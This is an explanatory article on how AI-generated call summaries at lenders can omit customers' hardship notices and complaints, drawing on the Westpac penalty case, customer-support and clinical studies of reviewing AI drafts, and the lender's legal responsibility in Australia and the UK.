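The lost forms affected later decisions too. Westpac recorded defaults on some customers' credit files and referred some accounts to debt collectors. According to Sophie Grace, ASIC also alleged that the bank had rejected at least 34 notices for insufficient information when its own malfunction had damaged the information customers sent. A hardship team could make the same mistake if a call summary omitted a borrower's reason and the team then refused the borrower for not giving one.

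The court ordered Westpac to pay A$26 million, after ASIC sought A$30 million and the bank proposed A$10 million. It found that Westpac had been grossly negligent, but not deliberate or reckless. When the bank pointed to NAB's smaller penalty, ASIC replied that NAB's case involved one kind of human error, whereas Westpac had defective systems and years of warnings. The Adviser's *Judge blasts Westpac as hefty hardship penalty handed down* reports a similar case against ANZ, in which a A$40 million sanction covered hundreds of mishandled hardship requests and wider failings.

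Westpac's case differs from AI summaries in two ways. Its customers had filled in a form about hardship, so nobody needed to interpret a passing remark, and the bank could count many of the lost forms afterwards. When a summary omits a hardship notice, there is no lost form to find, and a lender that has deleted the transcript may never know how many notices it missed.

### How staff come to depend on summaries

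Staff often start relying on AI notes because the notes help. In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 13 call-centre workers at a Chinese power company described a tool that transcribes calls live and fills in forms. One said he still sometimes typed his own notes but mainly relied on the transcript for phone numbers and addresses, and that he "really can't do without it". When his headset broke during a call and he couldn't hear the customer, he read the transcript and carried on.

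The same workers didn't trust the tool blindly. One team leader said its draft records needed so much trimming that typing a sentence or two could be quicker, and that accepting its default suggestions would cause many errors. Most of the workers ignored its alerts about angry customers. One said the software judged anger by volume and often mistook a normal voice for a bad attitude.

The same worker described a more worrying fault. On calls of over 30 minutes, perhaps with an upset customer who had many questions, the tool might transcribe only the first 10 or 15 minutes. This is one person's account of one system, but if the longest and angriest calls are the ones with incomplete transcripts, summaries based on those transcripts will tend to omit complaints.

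A better tool removes the need for this editing, which also removes one reason to check the summary. Airbnb's customer-support system, described in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, cut the share of working time that agents spent writing notes from 10% to 3%. It also saved time because agents read less of the original conversations. The average saving was 3% per case, rising to 9% for the most complex cases, which involved three or more agents. Staff therefore probably depend most on the notes in cases that involve the most agents.

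In this design, an early omission can easily last. Each time the customer writes or calls, the model receives the whole history and the notes so far, and is instructed to add only what is new in the latest exchange. If it leaves out a remark about money on Monday, it is unlikely to add it on Thursday. A second model then deletes notes it classifies as trivial. These deletions made the summaries about a quarter shorter and slightly less complete.

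Airbnb saves each note before and after an agent edits it, checks whether the edit improved it, and trains the model on the better examples. An agent who doesn't notice that a complaint is missing won't add it, so the model gets no example of that mistake. If agents often correct dates but rarely add missing complaints, the model will improve more at getting dates right than at including complaints.

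### How a missing complaint leaves the figures

Managers usually learn about a problem from totals, such as the number of complaints this quarter. If staff or software use the summaries to count complaints, a fault in the summaries also affects the total.

Suppose customers make 1,000 complaints by phone in one year, and the summaries mention 90% of them, so the company counts 900. The next year, a billing fault pushes the true number up to 1,200, but summaries from a new model mention only 70%, so the company counts 840. The reported figure has fallen by about 7% even though complaints have risen by 20%. Managers may think service has improved, and the company may send the wrong figure to its regulator.

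Omissions can also spoil the tests that should reveal them. Suppose 100 calls contain a complaint, but the summaries mention only 80 of those complaints. The company uses the summaries to list which calls contain complaints, then tests a new detector against that list. The detector finds 76 of the 80, so its measured recall is 95%. Its true recall could be as low as 76%, because the test doesn't count the 20 complaints the summaries left out.

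Choosing what to measure can have a similar effect. Airbnb's completeness score covers the customer's issue, the agent's commitments and the agent's solution. Those are reasonable priorities for a travel company, but summary A of the invented call would probably do well on all three. The issue was the payment date, the solution was the new date, and the agent promised to confirm the change by text message. At most, A would lose marks for leaving out the text message.

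Customer surveys may not reveal the omission either, because customers may answer them before they know about it. Airbnb found no change in customers' willingness to recommend it, but its surveys were sent within 14 days of the end of a case. An Australian lender normally has 21 days to decide on a hardship notice, so the borrower in the invented call could praise the friendly agent in the first week and discover only in the fourth that nobody had dealt with their inability to pay.

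To check the summaries, a company needs at least one figure that doesn't come from them. It could compare the number of complaints in its log each month with the number that a detector finds in the transcripts. If logged complaints fall while detected complaints rise, the summaries or the staff who read them are a likely cause.

### Can a reviewer catch the omission?

Many companies plan to rely on the agent to read and correct the draft. The closest evidence comes from a second study by Biro and colleagues (2025), who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

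AI judges find omissions much harder to detect than additions. Fox and colleagues conclude that people may not share this weakness, but they call the comparison only indicative because the tasks and materials differed. For a lender, people's low detection rate matters more than whether they find omissions harder to detect than additions. If 50 out of 1,000 summaries omit a trigger and agents catch 30% of the omissions, 35 remain. If a second reviewer compares the summaries with the transcripts, also catches 30%, and makes mistakes independently of the agents, about 25 remain. A second reviewer who reads only the summaries may miss all 35.

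An agent who has just finished a call might do better than a physician reading somebody else's message, because the agent heard the customer. But an agent who didn't recognise a hardship notice during the call is unlikely to notice that it is missing from the draft.

In Airbnb's paper, human annotators and an AI judge checked customer service notes against the conversations in 522 cases, and an expert auditor settled the right answers. The paper doesn't define its recall figures, but they make most sense as the share of faulty notes each caught. On that reading, the annotators caught 63% of the notes that failed to cover the customer's issue, but only 33% of those that left out an agent's commitment. The judge caught 59% and 58%, respectively. Such faults were rare, so a handful of cases could change these percentages a lot. The annotators' answers were also a majority vote over three passes,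 far more effort than an agent can spend between calls.

How often people edit AI drafts is weak evidence of how well they check them. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who could edit AI-written answers to patients' questions changed 23.6% of them. They spent an average of 28 seconds on each answer, versus 52 when they wrote their own. The drafts may have been good, as may the unedited summaries at NatWest. Only a test with planted errors can show how many faults the doctors let through.

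### When the software is usually right

In *Another potential AI problem*, Crosman (2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that is usually right.

A related effect is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment that shows how strong this bias can be. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced radiologists' fell from 82% to 46%.

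Wrong suggestions were far more common in this experiment than they would be in a good product. Readers can also see a wrong rating and disagree with it, which they can't do with an omission. It is therefore hard to say whether agents would do better or worse with summaries, but the experiment gives little reason to think experienced staff are immune.

AI-written explanations can make checking faster but less careful. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were correct. Some had only the document, some saw relevant passages from it, and some saw an explanation written by a language model. Both kinds of help saved time, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and detect fewer wrong ones.

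This favours showing agents the customer's words rather than the model's reasons for its summary. But passages linked to the summary can only support what it includes, so they don't show agents what it left out. Summary A could have three accurate links to the transcript, all to remarks about the payment date.

*LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an article in ETHOS, a journal of Singapore's Civil Service College, proposes showing people what a summary left out. In its example, a case worker checks a person's history in a summary that omits that the person cares for a seriously ill relative. The case worker may then overestimate the person's free time and money. Software could sort the omitted material into groups, so that the reader can quickly dismiss the greetings and notice a group about caring for relatives.

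The 17 facts missing from summary A of the invented call might fall into groups such as "contact details", "how the new date works", "money" and "health". An agent could scan these groups in a few seconds and open the last two. According to the article, the software may also be confidently wrong about what it left out. Showing the customer's own words in each group would reduce that risk, though agents would need longer to read them.

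The article also argues that testing in advance is not enough, because a summary that suits one reader may fail another. That is convincing for public officials who summarise all kinds of documents for changing purposes. It applies less to a lender, which already knows that every reader needs to see a hardship notice. The lender can test for that in advance and still give agents a way to look for the unexpected.

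### Were the old notes any better?

AI summaries replace notes that staff typed between calls, and those notes also left things out. Airbnb's agents wrote less complete notes than its model did, and the staff who spoke to Sumit failed to pass on five of his six hardship notices.

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated AI and clinician summaries of simulated patient records. The AI summary got the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases, where reviewers praised qualities such as not omitting important information. In one of these cases, the clinician's summary had a significant omission. The clinicians' summaries were rated at least as highly in the other 45 cases, so the study doesn't show that AI summaries were better overall.

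Readers notice some of what AI summaries leave out. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians who used AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of the feedback was positive. When the physicians found inaccuracies, they reported missing information more often than invented content. But they could report only the omissions they noticed, and a physician who opens the chart is more likely to notice one than an employee who reads only the summary of a customer's call.

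Even if agents' notes and AI summaries lose the same number of complaints, the losses are distributed differently. Suppose a lender has 200 agents who take equal numbers of calls, and one of them never writes down complaints. That agent affects 0.5% of calls, and a supervisor may notice that their notes differ from everyone else's. A prompt that leads the model to drop passing complaints affects every call, and the omission is harder to notice because all the summaries look alike. But the lender can fix the prompt once for everybody, whereas retraining 200 people takes months and doesn't always work.

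### Who answers for an omission?

The company is nearly always responsible for a missed hardship notice, even if a vendor's software wrote the summary that left it out. Australia's National Credit Code puts the duty to answer a hardship notice on the lender. A team at NAB, AFSH's parent company, handled every part of the hardship process for AFSH, but AFSH still had to pay a A$2.5 million penalty for leaving its own customers' notices unanswered. The Code makes no exception for lenders that have a parent company or an outside supplier do the work.

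The result is much the same in the UK, where the FCA's outsourcing rules hold a firm fully responsible for meeting its obligations even when it hands an important function to a supplier. The firm may recover some of its losses if the contract allows, but it can't tell a customer to complain to the supplier instead.

The UK and Australian financial regulators rely mainly on general rules to govern firms' use of AI. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan to add AI-specific rules and would use its existing framework, including the Consumer Duty and the rules that hold senior managers personally accountable. ASIC applies the ordinary duties of a licence holder, whatever technology the firm uses.

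The Westpac judgment shows some of what those ordinary duties require. The Federal Court of Australia declared that the bank lacked adequate systems to ensure that hardship notices reached the right team and were answered in time, and that it didn't do enough to review, monitor and investigate those systems. The court also ordered Westpac to fix its process and pay for an independent expert to report on whether the changes worked.

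A lender that uses AI summaries to pass on hardship notices would be wise to assume that declaration covers the summaries too. It would need to know how many notices get lost, have somebody investigate the warning signs and keep evidence that it did so. A lender that had measured a high miss rate and carried on would be in a worse position than one that made an honest effort and missed a few. Lenders still have good reason to measure, since Westpac's failure to investigate counted heavily against it.

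UK data protection law also applies to the summary itself. The personal data a company holds must be accurate, adequate for its purpose and limited to what is necessary. Summary A is accurate but arguably inadequate if colleagues use it to decide how to treat the borrower. People also have the right to have incomplete data about them completed, but the borrower would first have to ask for a copy of their file, and few people would think to do that after a pleasant call about a payment date. The data protection authority also expects most companies that process personal data with AI to assess the risks to people beforehand, and that assessment is a natural place to consider omissions.

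A vendor that only processes calls on the lender's instructions has some duties, such as keeping the data secure, but the lender normally remains responsible for whether the summary is fit for its purpose. To let the lender check this, the contract should require notice before the vendor changes the model or prompt, a record of which version produced each summary, and access to the transcripts for long enough to investigate a fault. Without the version record, a lender that discovers a month of faulty summaries can't tell which other customers the same fault affected.
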